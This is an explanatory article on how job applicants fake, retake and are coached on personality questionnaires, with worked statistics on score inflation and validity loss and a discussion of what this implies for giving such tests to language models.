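# Faking, Coaching and Leaked Items on Personality Tests: What Research on Job Applicants Says About Testing Language Models

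## What is faking on a personality test, and how is it measured?

Faking means deliberately answering a personality test in a way that makes a better impression than honest answers would. It is studied mainly in personnel psychology, because employers have given personality questionnaires to job applicants for decades, and applicants have an obvious reason to look good. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, describe it as a persistent challenge for any personality test with important consequences. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they too must decide how far to trust a flattering answer.

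### Traits, statements and the scoring key

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe differences in personality. They are extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation), conscientiousness (orderliness and diligence), openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). Each trait is a matter of degree. Test publishers often reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability.

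Personality tests usually use what psychologists call a single-stimulus format, in which the respondent rates how much they agree with one statement at a time. A typical example is the questionnaire on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page, which has 44 statements rated from 1 (disagree a lot) to 5 (agree a lot). Some statements describe the low end of a trait, so the scorer reverses their ratings. The scoring key specifies which trait each statement counts towards and in which direction.

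Suppose a respondent rates the invented statement "I leave my tax papers until the last evening" 4 out of 5. On a procrastination scale, the statement is positively keyed, so the score remains 4. On a conscientiousness scale, it is negatively keyed because it counts against the trait, so the scorer subtracts the rating from 6 and records a 2. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of such statements, uses the same rule. An answer of "Very Accurate" earns 5 points on a positively keyed statement and 1 point on a negatively keyed one, and the scale score is the sum of the points.

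The sum is meaningful only if the respondent follows the instructions. A sample questionnaire from the IPIP opens with the request "Describe yourself as you generally are now, not as you wish to be", but the scoring is the same whether or not the respondent does so.

### What counts as faking

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true level plus random error, X = T + e. Tett and Simonet (2011), in *Faking in Personality Assessment*, start their account of faking from that equation. Faking calls for a further term:

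X = T + D + e

Here T is the respondent's level on the trait, D is distortion, and e is the random error that would make the score vary even if the same person answered honestly twice. Seitz (2026), in *Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, points out that if D were the same for everyone, the ranking of candidates would stay the same and employers would only need suitable norms to interpret the scores. Differences in D are a problem because they can change the ranking. For example, an applicant with a true level of 40 who answers honestly scores 40, but an applicant with a true level of 36 who adds 6 points scores 42 and gets the interview.

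*Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* (Frick, 2021) distinguishes faking from other departures from the truth, namely self-deception, careless answering and response styles. Response styles are habits of using the rating scale in a certain way regardless of the statement, such as agreeing with everything. A second invented statement, "I lay out my clothes the night before", helps show how these differ. It counts positively towards conscientiousness, and adding its score to that of the statement about tax papers gives a total between 2 and 10.

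Someone who habitually agrees rates both statements 5. Reverse scoring turns the 5 for the tax papers into a 1, so the total is 6, the middle of the range. A careless respondent who ticks the middle column throughout also gets 6, and one who ticks at random gets 6 on average. A faker rates the clothes 5 and the tax papers 1, and scores 10. A self-deceiver, who sincerely believes they are orderly though friends and colleagues don't see them that way, gives the same answers and also scores 10. Reversed statements therefore help against habitual agreement and some carelessness, but they can't distinguish a faker from a self-deceiver, because the two differ only in intent.

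Seitz, following an older scheme by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, treats faking and self-deception as forms of socially desirable responding, which means giving answers that society approves of. Self-deception protects a person's private self-image, while faking is deliberate and aimed at an audience.

Intention is also hard to use as a criterion for faking. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, adopt four types of faking from earlier work by Griffith and colleagues. In fraudulent faking, applicants answer the opposite of what they believe about themselves. In exaggeration, they overstate the truth, sometimes unintentionally, which Tett and Simonet consider closer to self-deception. In reactive responding, they give the answer they think the organisation wants without consulting their view of themselves. In self-presentation, they convey the reputation they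 intend to maintain on the job.

Reactive responding is hard to classify because the applicant answers without comparing the answers to their real self, and so does not lie about it. Tett and Simonet still call it faking, because the applicant has chosen to reject the purpose of the test, which is to find people who fit the work. They also report that some self-presentation theorists take the stricter position that faking does not exist, because there is no real self to check the answers against. Few personnel psychologists need to settle this question, but it is more pressing for language models, because it is unclear whether a model has any honest score to depart from.

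### Why people fake

Tett and Simonet (2011) treat faking as a kind of performance and model it as the product of opportunity, ability and motivation. Ability includes seeing what a statement measures and which answer an employer would like. Opportunity is roughly how much room the test and the situation leave for faking; an applicant whose honest answers are already at the top of the scale has none. Multiplying the three factors implies that if any one is zero, there is no faking, however strong the other two are.

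Expectancy theory, which Victor Vroom proposed in 1964 as a general account of motivation at work, divides the motivation to fake into three parts. An applicant has to want the job (valence), believe that a good-looking profile helps to get it (instrumentality), and believe that they can produce one (expectancy). Researchers have tested this with online workers who filled in a personality questionnaire for research and, three months later, filled it in again to apply for a well-paid one-off task. The best predictor of faking was how much the workers wanted the task. Brighter workers faked somewhat more once the analysis allowed for other differences, but ability did not strengthen the effect of motivation, so the two effects seemed to add rather than multiply.

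### What fakers do, statement by statement

In *Faking in Self-Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) asked students to fake their scores and then describe in writing how they had done it. The students imagined either that they had been out of work for a year and were applying for a very attractive job, or that they wanted to escape an offer of a very unattractive one. They then faked high or low scores on extraversion or on need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking. The researchers sorted the 533 written reports into 22 broad behaviours and 13 narrower ones, and arranged these by the steps people go through to answer any question: understanding it, recalling something relevant, judging, and responding.

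In 81 per cent of the reports, the students had worked out what the scale measured. In 60 per cent, they had in effect guessed the scoring key, agreeing with statements that matched the desired impression or disagreeing with those that contradicted it. In 14 per cent, they role-played. Most of these students imagined a person who had the trait, and far fewer thought about the ideal employee.

The students often showed restraint as well. Only 8 per cent of the reports describe extreme answers throughout, while 35 per cent describe them on selected statements. In 20 per cent the students took care not to overdo it, and in 6 per cent they gave some neutral answers. Röhner and colleagues counted 137 different combinations of behaviours, 88 of which occurred only once.

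These percentages don't show how often job applicants fake in these ways. They combine faking high with faking low, and extreme answers throughout were more common when students faked high. The researchers also told the students which trait the scale measured, whereas applicants have to guess. The coding also involves some interpretation. Röhner and colleagues classify selective extreme answers as attempts to avoid detection, but a student may simply have thought some statements revealed more about the trait than others.

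Even so, the reports sit badly with the idea of D as one fixed amount that a person adds to every answer. Frick offers an alternative. In a mixture model, each answer comes either from an honest process or from a faking process, with some probability p of faking:

P(answer) = p × P(answer if faking) + (1 − p) × P(answer if honest)

Suppose a respondent has a 0.3 probability of faking a given statement, and chooses "strongly agree" with probability 0.9 when faking and 0.2 when honest. The probability of a "strongly agree" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Frick built the model for forced-choice questionnaires, in which respondents rank statements against each other, but the same reasoning applies to other formats. People in a high-stakes test may answer honestly because they do not care to fake, because their honest answer already looks good, or because no option looks better than the others.

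### Three research designs

Nobody observes D directly, so researchers compare scores from situations in which it ought to differ.

The simplest way to measure faking is to tell people to fake. In an instructed-faking study, participants answer under normal instructions, and either the same people or a separate group answer under instructions to make the best possible impression. Researchers can assign people to these conditions at random, so they can attribute a difference in scores to the instruction. Röhner and colleagues used data of this kind that included a control group, which took the questionnaire twice under normal instructions. This guards against mistaking a practice effect (a change caused by taking the test a second time) for faking. Such studies measure how far people can push their scores. They can't show how much applicants actually fake, because the instruction supplies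 a motive that real applicants have in varying degrees and removes the fear of getting caught.

Comparing real applicants with people who are not applying, often employees already in the job, brings in real motives. It also brings in different people. The gap between the two averages is

(T of applicants − T of others) + (D of applicants − D of others)

and the data give only the total. If outgoing people apply for sales jobs, a sales applicant pool will score high on extraversion with no faking at all. The comparison could also err the other way, if the employer hired the current staff for the very trait in question. Nor can it pick out who faked, because each person has only one score.

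The third design tests the same people under high and low stakes, as Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) did in *Testing personality in student selection* with candidates for teacher training. Subtracting one score from the other removes T, if the trait has not changed between tests, and leaves the change in distortion plus the errors of both tests. This design is the most informative but the hardest to arrange, since few employers will let a researcher retest their applicants. Dunlop and colleagues call for more studies of this kind, with real applicants and larger samples. However, people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, and the low-stakes score is a baseline rather than a true measure of the trait, because people flatter themselves in anonymous surveys too.

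### An effect size by hand

To compare results across questionnaires with different scales, psychologists use the effect size d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean). The extraversion scale in the work of Röhner and colleagues has twelve statements, each worth 0 to 4 points. They cite a published mean of 28.38 and a standard deviation of 6.70. Suppose that a group of applicants averages 31.73. Then

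d = (31.73 − 28.38) / 6.70 = 3.35 / 6.70 = 0.50

The applicants score half a standard deviation higher than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant outscores about 69 per cent of that group. This difference of 3.35 points requires answering only three or four of the twelve statements one step higher on the rating scale.

The size of d depends on which standard deviation is used as the divisor. Suppose the same people took the test twice, all of them faked by 3.35 points the second time, and their changes differed only because of random error. The scale's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is not error, is about 0.80. The error in one sitting then has a standard deviation of 6.70 × √0.20, or 3.00, and the difference between two sittings has a standard deviation of 3.00 × √2, or 4.24. Some researchers divide the 3.35 points by 4.24, which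 gives d = 0.79, while dividing by 6.70, the standard deviation of the scores themselves, gives d = 0.50. Both values are correct, but comparing them directly would suggest a difference in faking when only the divisor differs.

The 4.24 figure also limits what we can conclude about a single applicant. Error alone will often change a person's score by 4 points between sittings, and occasionally by 8. A group average can therefore show that some people in the group faked without showing who they were.

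### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Much of that text comes from the web, and it may well include personality questionnaires and their scoring keys. In post-training, they train the model further on example conversations and on judgements of which replies are better. This turns it into an assistant with a consistent manner.

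To test a language model, a researcher puts the instruction, the statement and the rating scale into a prompt and asks for a number. The researcher then records either the model's written answer or the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 5, and applies the ordinary scoring key. Some details have no close parallel in human testing. The researcher can put all the statements into one conversation, where the model's earlier answers become part of the text from which it computes later ones, or start a new conversation for each statement so that nothing carries over and the test can be repeated a thousand times. To instruct the model to fake, the researcher adds one line to the prompt, which might say that the model is applying for a job or give it a persona, meaning a character to answer as. The same model can take the test with and without that line, which makes the difference between the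 two scores easy to compute. However, an applicant's fear of losing a real job has no obvious equivalent in a model.

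## How much do job applicants fake, and does it harm the test?

On average, applicants raise their scores by about half a standard deviation on conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that employers most obviously want. Estimates for the other traits vary more. Personnel psychologists mostly agree on these findings, but have argued since the 1990s about whether the faking matters. Much of the argument is about whether it lowers criterion validity, the correlation between test scores and an outside measure the employer wants to predict, usually performance at work.

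### How far scores rise

When researchers tell people to fake, scores go up substantially. Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin (1995) pooled such studies in a meta-analysis and found that faking can raise scores by nearly half a standard deviation, as Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) report in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*. Viswesvaran and Ones published another meta-analysis of instructed faking in 1999, which later researchers use as a benchmark for how much people can fake when they try.

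Real applicants seem to fake less. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45) and emotional stability (0.44), but only slightly higher on openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). These differences were smaller than those Viswesvaran and Ones found. The order of the traits by size of difference changed considerably for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants mostly adjust the answers they think matter for the job. Scales that measured the Big Five directly also showed larger differences than scales that measured them indirectly.

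*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Scores were moderately higher when a job was at stake. ITB's guide for universities, *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), gives the effects in Hu and Connelly's analysis as about 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion.

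The figure for extraversion is four times what Birkeland and colleagues found. Both can be right if the comparison group was really more extraverted than the applicants, by about 0.33 standard deviations, which could happen if employers had hired their current staff for being outgoing. The two meta-analyses may also have covered different jobs, or divided the gap in scores by different standard deviations.

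Hu and Connelly also found that the gap was larger, and people's rankings changed more, when people took the test as applicants first. This may be partly because people who answer honestly first repeat some of those answers when they apply. Selection could also contribute. If the employer hired partly on the test and researchers retest only the people who got the job, the group will include people whose first score was high by luck. With a reliability of 0.80, a group that averaged one standard deviation above the mean as applicants would average only 0.80 standard deviations above it the second time, even if nobody had faked.

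The questionnaire's format also matters. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) reports an overall score inflation of only 0.06 in forced-choice questionnaires.

These averages don't show how many applicants fake. An average rise of half a standard deviation could mean that every applicant's score rose by that much, or that half the applicants' scores rose by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. Tett and Simonet (2021) cite estimates of the share of fakers that range from about 14 per cent in the 1960s to 30 and even 62 per cent in the 2000s. They see a rising trend, but the estimates could also differ because researchers counted fakers differently. The share of applicants who fake matters to an employer at least as much as the average rise.

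### Why inflation alone need not matter

Suppose that 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and that their honest conscientiousness scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the employer hires the 10 highest scorers, the cut-off is about 63. If every applicant inflates their score by 10 points, the cut-off rises to 73, but the same ten people get the jobs and the correlation between scores and later performance does not change. The inflation misleads the employer only if it judges the scores against an outside standard. For example, if it had set a pass mark of 63 in advance, based on honest answers, about 39 applicants would pass instead of 10.

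Now suppose that only 33 of the 100 add 10 points, and that they are as conscientious as the rest. The cut-off is then about 68. On average, the fakers get seven of the ten jobs, compared with about three if everyone had answered honestly. Four people who would have been hired on honest scores lose their jobs to fakers whose honest scores were between about 58 and 63.

| | Cut-off | Jobs that go to the 33 | Hires who change |
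|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes | 63 | about 3 | – |
| All 100 add 10 points | 73 | about 3 | none |
| Only the 33 add 10 points | 68 | about 7 | about 4 |

The employer loses much less than those four people do. The average honest score of the ten people hired falls only from about 68 to 66. If faking is unrelated to job performance, the correlation between test scores and performance falls by about a tenth, for example from 0.25 to 0.23. Few studies are large enough to detect a drop of that size, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation could conclude that faking was harmless even though it had changed four of the ten hires.

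Unequal distortion doesn't always change the applicants' order, though. If every applicant closed a quarter of the gap between their honest score and the maximum, the lowest scorers would add the most, but the ranking would stay the same. Real applicants may partly follow this pattern. In the example with 33 fakers, the standard deviation of the scores grows from 10 to about 11, whereas Hu and Connelly found slightly less spread among applicants than in low-stakes testing. One would expect less spread if people with low honest scores add more, which they have more room to do. Tett and Simonet conclude from this that the biggest fakers are likely to be the people an employer least wants.

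Faking reorders applicants more when people with the same honest score differ more in how much they inflate it. Tett and Simonet cite a simulation by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which 30 per cent of applicants faked by 1.5 standard deviations. This severely damaged the test's construct validity, the extent to which its scores measure the intended trait.

### A hiring list at a ski resort

Rosse and colleagues looked for this kind of reshuffling at a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort. They gave the same questionnaire to 197 applicants and 73 employees in the same jobs. Most of the applicants wanted seasonal work as housekeepers, laundry attendants, maintenance workers or front-desk clerks. The researchers promised the employees that management would not see individual answers. Averaged across the traits measured, the applicants' scores were 0.65 standard deviations more favourable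 than the employees'. Rosse and colleagues doubt that the applicants really had better personalities, because the firm had been hiring similar people from the same labour market for years.

The questionnaire also contained an impression management scale, a set of items on rare virtues and common faults that is meant to flag people who claim to be too good. Rosse and colleagues called a score extreme if it was at least three standard deviations above the employees' average. Of the 162 applicants with complete data, 21 (13 per cent) had extreme scores. The researchers then ranked the applicants by conscientiousness, as if the firm were hiring from the top down. Seven of the top eight had extreme scores, as did nine of the top sixteen. In the top half of the list, 19 of 81 did, less than a quarter. A more selective employer would therefore have hired a larger share of people who had probably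 exaggerated.

The group had only eight people, and the hiring was hypothetical because the firm also used an ability test and an interview. Very scrupulous people can claim rare virtues truthfully, so some of the seven may have been honest. But this is the pattern we would expect from the arithmetic when applicants distort by different amounts, and we could easily have missed it by looking only at a correlation across all 162 applicants.

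### The case that faking does little harm

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) made the best-known defence of personality tests. They pooled studies that had used social desirability scales, which resemble the impression management scale at the ski resort, and concluded that statistically removing the influence of these scores did not make personality a better predictor of job performance. It should have done so if the scores were masking the relationship between the two. Social desirability scores were also almost unrelated to job performance (a correlation of 0.01). *The Effects of Social Desirability and Faking on Personality and Integrity Assessment* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 1998) concluded that social desirability was "not much of a concern" in hiring.

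Rosse and colleagues raise two objections. One is that most of the scales in this research mix faking with self-deception. The other is that removing faking would barely change the correlation even if the scales measured it perfectly. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates 0.20 with performance, and that a perfect faking scale correlates zero with performance and 0.43 with conscientiousness, the average that Rosse and colleagues found among their applicants for the impression management scale. Taking out everything that conscientiousness shares with the faking scale gives

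0.20 / √(1 − 0.43²) = 0.22

An improvement of 0.02 is too small for most studies to detect, so the 1996 result is consistent both with faking doing no harm and with faking changing a good part of the hiring list.

In *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) studied 5,266 rejected job applicants who applied to the same employer again six months later and retook the same test. Few scored higher the second time, though they had good reason to try, and Hogan and colleagues concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring. However, the applicants wanted the job both times, so comparing their two scores can't reveal any distortion they repeated. If they had all added 5 points to their scores on both tests, the difference between the two scores would be the same.

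Tett and Simonet quote Hogan and colleagues as summarizing the evidence as "all faking all the time" and concluding that faking doesn't matter. *How Faking Impacts Personality Assessment Results* explains the reasoning. It comes from Hogan Assessments, which publishes the test in question and so has an interest in the answer. Like the stricter self-presentation theorists, the company rejects the idea of a true self. It argues that people try to make a good impression whenever they deal with others, including when they fill in a questionnaire, and that the test predicts their reputation, meaning how others will describe them. It also says that a person's social manner, like handwriting, is hard to disguise.

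The company also claims that people can't or don't fake their answers, which is hard to reconcile with studies in which participants readily fake when told to. The argument about reputation is more serious because it doesn't depend on that claim. If people who look good on the test also later look good at work, an employer may not care whether their answers were accurate.

Some psychologists regard faking as a useful skill. *Reconsidering the use of personality tests in personnel selection contexts* (Morgeson and colleagues, 2007) presents a discussion among five former editors of leading journals in the field. One of them, John Hollenbeck, doubted that anyone who couldn't fake a personality item could get through a day of smiling at children in a Disney park. Tett and Simonet cite evidence on both sides. In a study by Ingold and colleagues (2015), people who faked more received better performance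 ratings from their supervisors. In a study by Peterson and colleagues (2011), people who faked more on a conscientiousness scale behaved worse at work. Both could be true, since a person who is good at managing impressions may also be good at hiding poor work from a supervisor.

Tett and Simonet make two further arguments against treating faking as a skill. First, if social skill or job knowledge predicts performance, an employer can measure it more accurately with a direct test than with a questionnaire labelled "conscientiousness". Second, knowing that one ought to fake is an advantage only while other applicants don't know it. Once everyone fakes, the test only separates people who fake well from people who fake badly.

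Applicants' personality scores seem to partly reflect cognitive ability. In a meta-analysis by Schilling and colleagues (2021), which Tett and Simonet cite, average correlations between cognitive ability and personality scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.16 outside hiring and from 0.11 to 0.26 in hiring. Clever applicants may be better at working out which answers an employer wants. If so, an employer that also gives an ability test is partly measuring ability twice, and learns less than it thinks about whether the applicant is organised.

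### How much validity is lost

A more direct approach compares how well a test predicts performance with and without a job at stake. *Comparing applicants and incumbents* (Jeong et al., 2017) did this with four samples, each made up of applicants and current employees in the same occupation. According to Tett and Simonet, the average correlation between test scores and performance was 0.28 for employees and 0.08 for applicants, and it was lower for applicants in all four samples.

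Faking may not explain the whole difference. Employers can only rate the performance of people they hire, and if they hire by test score, those people will have similar scores. That weakens the correlation between scores and performance even if everyone answers honestly. For example, if the correlation was 0.28 among all applicants and an employer hired the top tenth by score, the correlation among the people hired would be only about 0.12. Few employers rely so heavily on one score, and the current employees had passed some kind of selection too, so the real effect is probably smaller.

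*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* avoids this problem. It compares existing and applicant consumers at two large financial institutions, with nearly 3,000 people in each of two samples and without the usual narrowing of scores among the applicants. The test predicted about equally well in both groups. This is real counter-evidence, but consumers of financial services may not distort the same answers as job applicants.

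Two meta-analyses from 2025 are much broader. In one of them, *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues collected 80 pairs of samples, each matching a group that had answered honestly with a group that had a reason to look good. The second group had been told to fake in 55 of the pairs and consisted of real applicants in the other 25. Depending on the trait, correlations with the outside measure were 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the second group, which left 64 to 72 per cent of the original validity. The loss was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that Birkeland and colleagues had found applicants inflated most. It appeared among real applicants as well as people told to fake.

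*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, compares the two settings in two ways. Across unmatched studies, average validity was 0.17 in 20 low-stakes studies and 0.13 in 215 high-stakes studies, so tests kept about 76 per cent of their validity when the stakes were high. Across matched studies, average validity was 0.27 in low-stakes settings and 0.12 in high-stakes ones, so tests kept only 44 per cent.

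The matched comparison is better in principle because it removes many of the differences between the low-stakes and high-stakes studies. Without matching, the studies may differ in their tests, jobs and performance measures, and any of these differences could hide part of the loss or exaggerate it. But Speer and colleagues also matched their samples and found a smaller loss.

Speer and colleagues and Loy and colleagues disagree mostly about how well the tests work when people are honest. The midpoints of the ranges that Speer and colleagues report are an average loss of 0.065 and 68 per cent of validity retained, which together imply that validity falls from about 0.20 to 0.14. Loy and colleagues found similar validities of 0.12 and 0.13 with a job at stake. The estimates for honest answers differ more, at about 0.20 for Speer and colleagues and 0.27 for the matched studies of Loy and colleagues.

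The starting points could differ for several reasons. Speer and colleagues averaged the results for each of the Big Five and found a loss whether or not the trait was relevant to the job, while Loy and colleagues give one figure for personality tests in general. If their matched studies more often used scales chosen to suit the job, honest answers would have predicted performance better, and faking could have caused a larger loss. More than two thirds of the pairs in the first meta-analysis came from instructed faking, while the second compared employment settings. People who all get the same instruction to fake may distort their answers by more similar amounts than applicants do, which would change their ranking less. Few validation studies use real applicants, so a handful of unusual samples could also move the average. The four samples of Jeong and colleagues, for example, showed a drop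 from 0.28 to 0.08.

The studies agree that when a job is at stake, personality test scores correlate with job performance at about 0.12 to 0.14, and this is more useful to an employer than what they disagree about. Suppose an employer picks two people at random, and scores and performance both follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.13, the person with the higher score is also the better worker 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This would rise to 56 per cent with a correlation of 0.20 and 59 per cent with 0.27. So the test helps, especially over many hires, but it is not a strong predictor even without faking, and faking weakens it further.

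This is close to the conclusion of Dunlop and colleagues' review, that validity declines but useful prediction remains. It doesn't fit either side of the older argument well, because faking does damage the test, contrary to Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss and to Hogan and colleagues, but doesn't make the scores worthless. Both 2025 meta-analyses also warn employers against relying on validity figures from current employees, who weren't competing for a job. Loy and colleagues would treat such figures as provisional until the employer has data from real applicants.

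### Ranking language models

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of language models on a personality questionnaire. Suppose ten models take an agreeableness scale, and post-training has raised each model's average rating by half a point out of five without changing how it treats users. The scores would be too high by human norms, so a claim such as "this model is more agreeable than 90 per cent of people" would be wrong. But the models would still be in the right order, and their scores would correlate just as well with a measure of their conduct.

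If post-training had raised the ratings of only three of the ten models, those three would move up the ranking without behaving any more agreeably. The human evidence gives no reason to assume that the distortion is equal across models. Applicants for the same seasonal jobs at the same resort distorted their answers by very different amounts, and models come from developers who train them in different ways. The risk is greatest when models have similar scores. If the ten models' undistorted scores were within 0.3 points of one another, distortions that differed by that much could put the models in almost any order.

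With people, researchers can check for this damage by correlating scores with job performance in hundreds or thousands of cases. This is much harder with ten models, because a correlation in a sample that small has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the average validities for people in these studies are all below 0.30. To find out whether distortion had reordered the models, a researcher would need many more models, or a questionnaire that predicts conduct far better in models than in people.

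## What do coaching and retaking the test change?

People who fail a personality test and take it again often score higher. In field studies, the average gain on a trait ranges from almost nothing to more than a standard deviation. The size of the gain seems to depend largely on what people learned between the two sittings. Some of them may have been coached, meaning that a trainer, a colleague or a guide advised them on how to answer. The effect of coaching is hard to separate from the effect of practice, because the sittings are often months apart and candidates can pick up plenty of advice in that time.

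### Four studies of retaking

The smallest gains come from Hogan and colleagues' study of rejected outside applicants for a customer service job. At most 5.2 per cent of them improved on any one scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Hausknecht (2010), in *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, puts the average gain at no more than 0.10 standard deviations on any scale. Hogan Assessments, the test's publisher, says in *How to defend personality measurement* that scores rose by more than the test's error for 2.5 per cent of the applicants and fell by more than that for another 2.5 per cent. If the allowance for error covers 95 per cent of random changes, chance alone would produce the same figures.

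Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly (2007), in *Personality assessment across selection and development contexts*, found 713 people in an assessment firm's records who had taken the California Psychological Inventory twice. Some sittings were to get a job and others were for the person's own development, with much less at stake. The largest gains, 0.26 on average, came from people who took it first for development and then to get a job. The time between sittings ranged from 12 days to seven years and was unrelated to the change in scores, which suggests the gains did not come from slow changes in personality.

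Hausknecht followed 15,338 candidates for supervisory jobs at hotels and casinos in the United States between 2003 and 2007. Of these, 3,161 failed a set of personality and ability tests, and 301 of them tried again, typically after ten months. Their gains reached 0.64 on one personality scale. The largest gains, which Hausknecht gives as 0.72 to 1.17 depending on the trait, come from 470 managers at a large retailer who took a test twice while seeking promotion. Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011) report on this company in *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking*.

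| Study | Who took the test twice | Result of the first sitting | Average gain (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogan and colleagues | Outside applicants for a customer service job | Rejected | 0.10 at most |
| Ellingson and colleagues | People in various jobs and organisations | None; the test was for development | 0.26 |
| Hausknecht | Internal and outside candidates for supervisory jobs | Failed | −0.27 to 0.64 |
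| Landers and colleagues | Managers seeking promotion | Failed | 0.72 to 1.17 |

Having failed the first time is one likely reason for the spread. Hausknecht also had data on 56 candidates who retook the test after passing, for example because they were applying at another hotel or their old result had expired. Their scores barely changed, with an average d of −0.02 across the eight personality scales, compared with 0.23 for those who had failed. So having seen the questions before did little by itself to change personality scores. Candidates who had failed had more reason to change their answers than those who had passed.

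Knowing why they failed should help candidates decide what to change. Holladay, David and Johnson (2013), in *Retesting personality in employee selection*, studied job applicants who took an unsupervised personality test twice. Applicants who learned that they had been rejected because of a low personality score were more likely to use faking strategies the second time, and their scores changed more than those of applicants who got no feedback or a comparison group of students with no reason to fake.

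Inside knowledge is another plausible reason. Employees seeking promotion can ask colleagues what worked, and some employers give them more feedback than outsiders get. At the hotels and casinos, outside candidates learned only whether they had passed, while internal candidates also got a three-page summary of their results. After failing, internal candidates had more than four times the odds of trying again that outsiders had. But among people with the same first score, internal candidates scored about two points lower than outsiders on cautiousness when they retook the test, and there was no statistically significant difference on the other seven scales. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, but they give little support to the idea that the summary taught people how to pass.

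The four studies also used four different questionnaires, so some of the spread may come from the tests themselves.

### Gains on a forced-choice test

The hotel and casino candidates took the Gordon Personal Profile and Inventory, a forced-choice questionnaire with 38 groups of four phrases. In each group, respondents mark the phrase most like them and the phrase least like them. The candidates took the same form both times. Four of the questionnaire's eight scales made up 65 per cent of the pass mark, and two ability tests made up the rest.

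The table gives average scores for the 301 people who failed and tried again. The last column gives the average first-attempt scores of all 15,338 candidates, calculated from the group averages that Hausknecht reports.

| Scale | Weight in pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain (d) | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascendancy (assertiveness) | 15% | 22.4 | 24.6 | 0.64 | 24.6 |
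| Personal relations | 20% | 26.8 | 28.1 | 0.29 | 29.2 |
| Original thinking | 10% | 26.6 | 28.4 | 0.46 | 29.3 |
| Vigour | 20% | 28.3 | 29.7 | 0.37 | 30.5 |
| Sociability | none | 21.7 | 23.5 | 0.48 | 23.0 |
| Responsibility | none | 28.9 | 28.7 | −0.04 | 30.2 |
| Emotional stability | none | 26.3 | 25.9 | −0.10 | 26.9 |
| Cautiousness | none | 26.4 | 25.2 | −0.27 | 26.0 |

Scores rose mostly on the scales that counted. The average gain was 0.44 on those four scales and 0.02 on the other four. The exception was sociability, which rose even though it didn't count. It correlates closely with ascendancy, so a candidate who tries to come across as a confident boss will probably raise both scores.

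The forced-choice format did not prevent these gains. One reason is that the Gordon inventory is only partly ipsative. On a fully ipsative test, the scores add up to a fixed total, so a gain on one scale means a loss on another. Here the eight averages add up to 207.4 on the first attempt and 214.2 on the second, so the candidates' gains were larger than their losses. Some of the fall in cautiousness may still be a side effect of choosing bolder phrases.

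With this format, an average across scales can also hide larger gains on some of them. The average gain across all eight scales is only 0.23, about half the gain on the scales that decided who passed. Likewise, the overall inflation of 0.06 that Cao and Drasgow found in forced-choice tests could hide larger gains on the traits an employer cares about. The managers at the retailer rated statements one at a time, so the difference in format may partly explain why their gains differed from those at the hotels and casinos.

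### How much is regression to the mean?

People who fail a test partly through bad luck tend to score higher the next time even if they answer in exactly the same spirit, just as people hired partly through good luck tend to score lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between first and second scores, and the average and spread stay the same, then

expected gain = (1 − r) × distance below the mean

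If a test's retest correlation is 0.7, someone who scores one standard deviation below the mean can expect to gain 0.3 standard deviations on the retest, even without faking.

This is too little to explain the gains at the retailer. Regression alone would raise the managers' scores by 0.72 only if they had started 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, and a gain of 1.17 would require starting 3.9 below it. But the formula may help explain why the applicants in Hogan and colleagues' study hardly changed. If they gained at most 0.10, they probably started no more than a third of a standard deviation below average. The employer may therefore have rejected most of them for reasons other than their personality scores, which would have given them little reason to change their answers.

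At the hotels and casinos, regression to the mean probably explains part of the gains. On ascendancy, the candidates started 2.2 points below the average of all candidates, so a retest correlation of 0.7 would raise their score by about 0.7 points, but they gained 2.3. Regression doesn't fit the changes on other scales, because it moves a group towards the average but not past it. Sociability rose from below the average to above it, and cautiousness fell from above to below. Responsibility and emotional stability started below average and didn't rise. The comparison is rough, because internal candidates were more likely to try again and their average may differ from everyone else's. Still, luck alone is unlikely to have produced this pattern, which might well come from people deciding to seem bolder.

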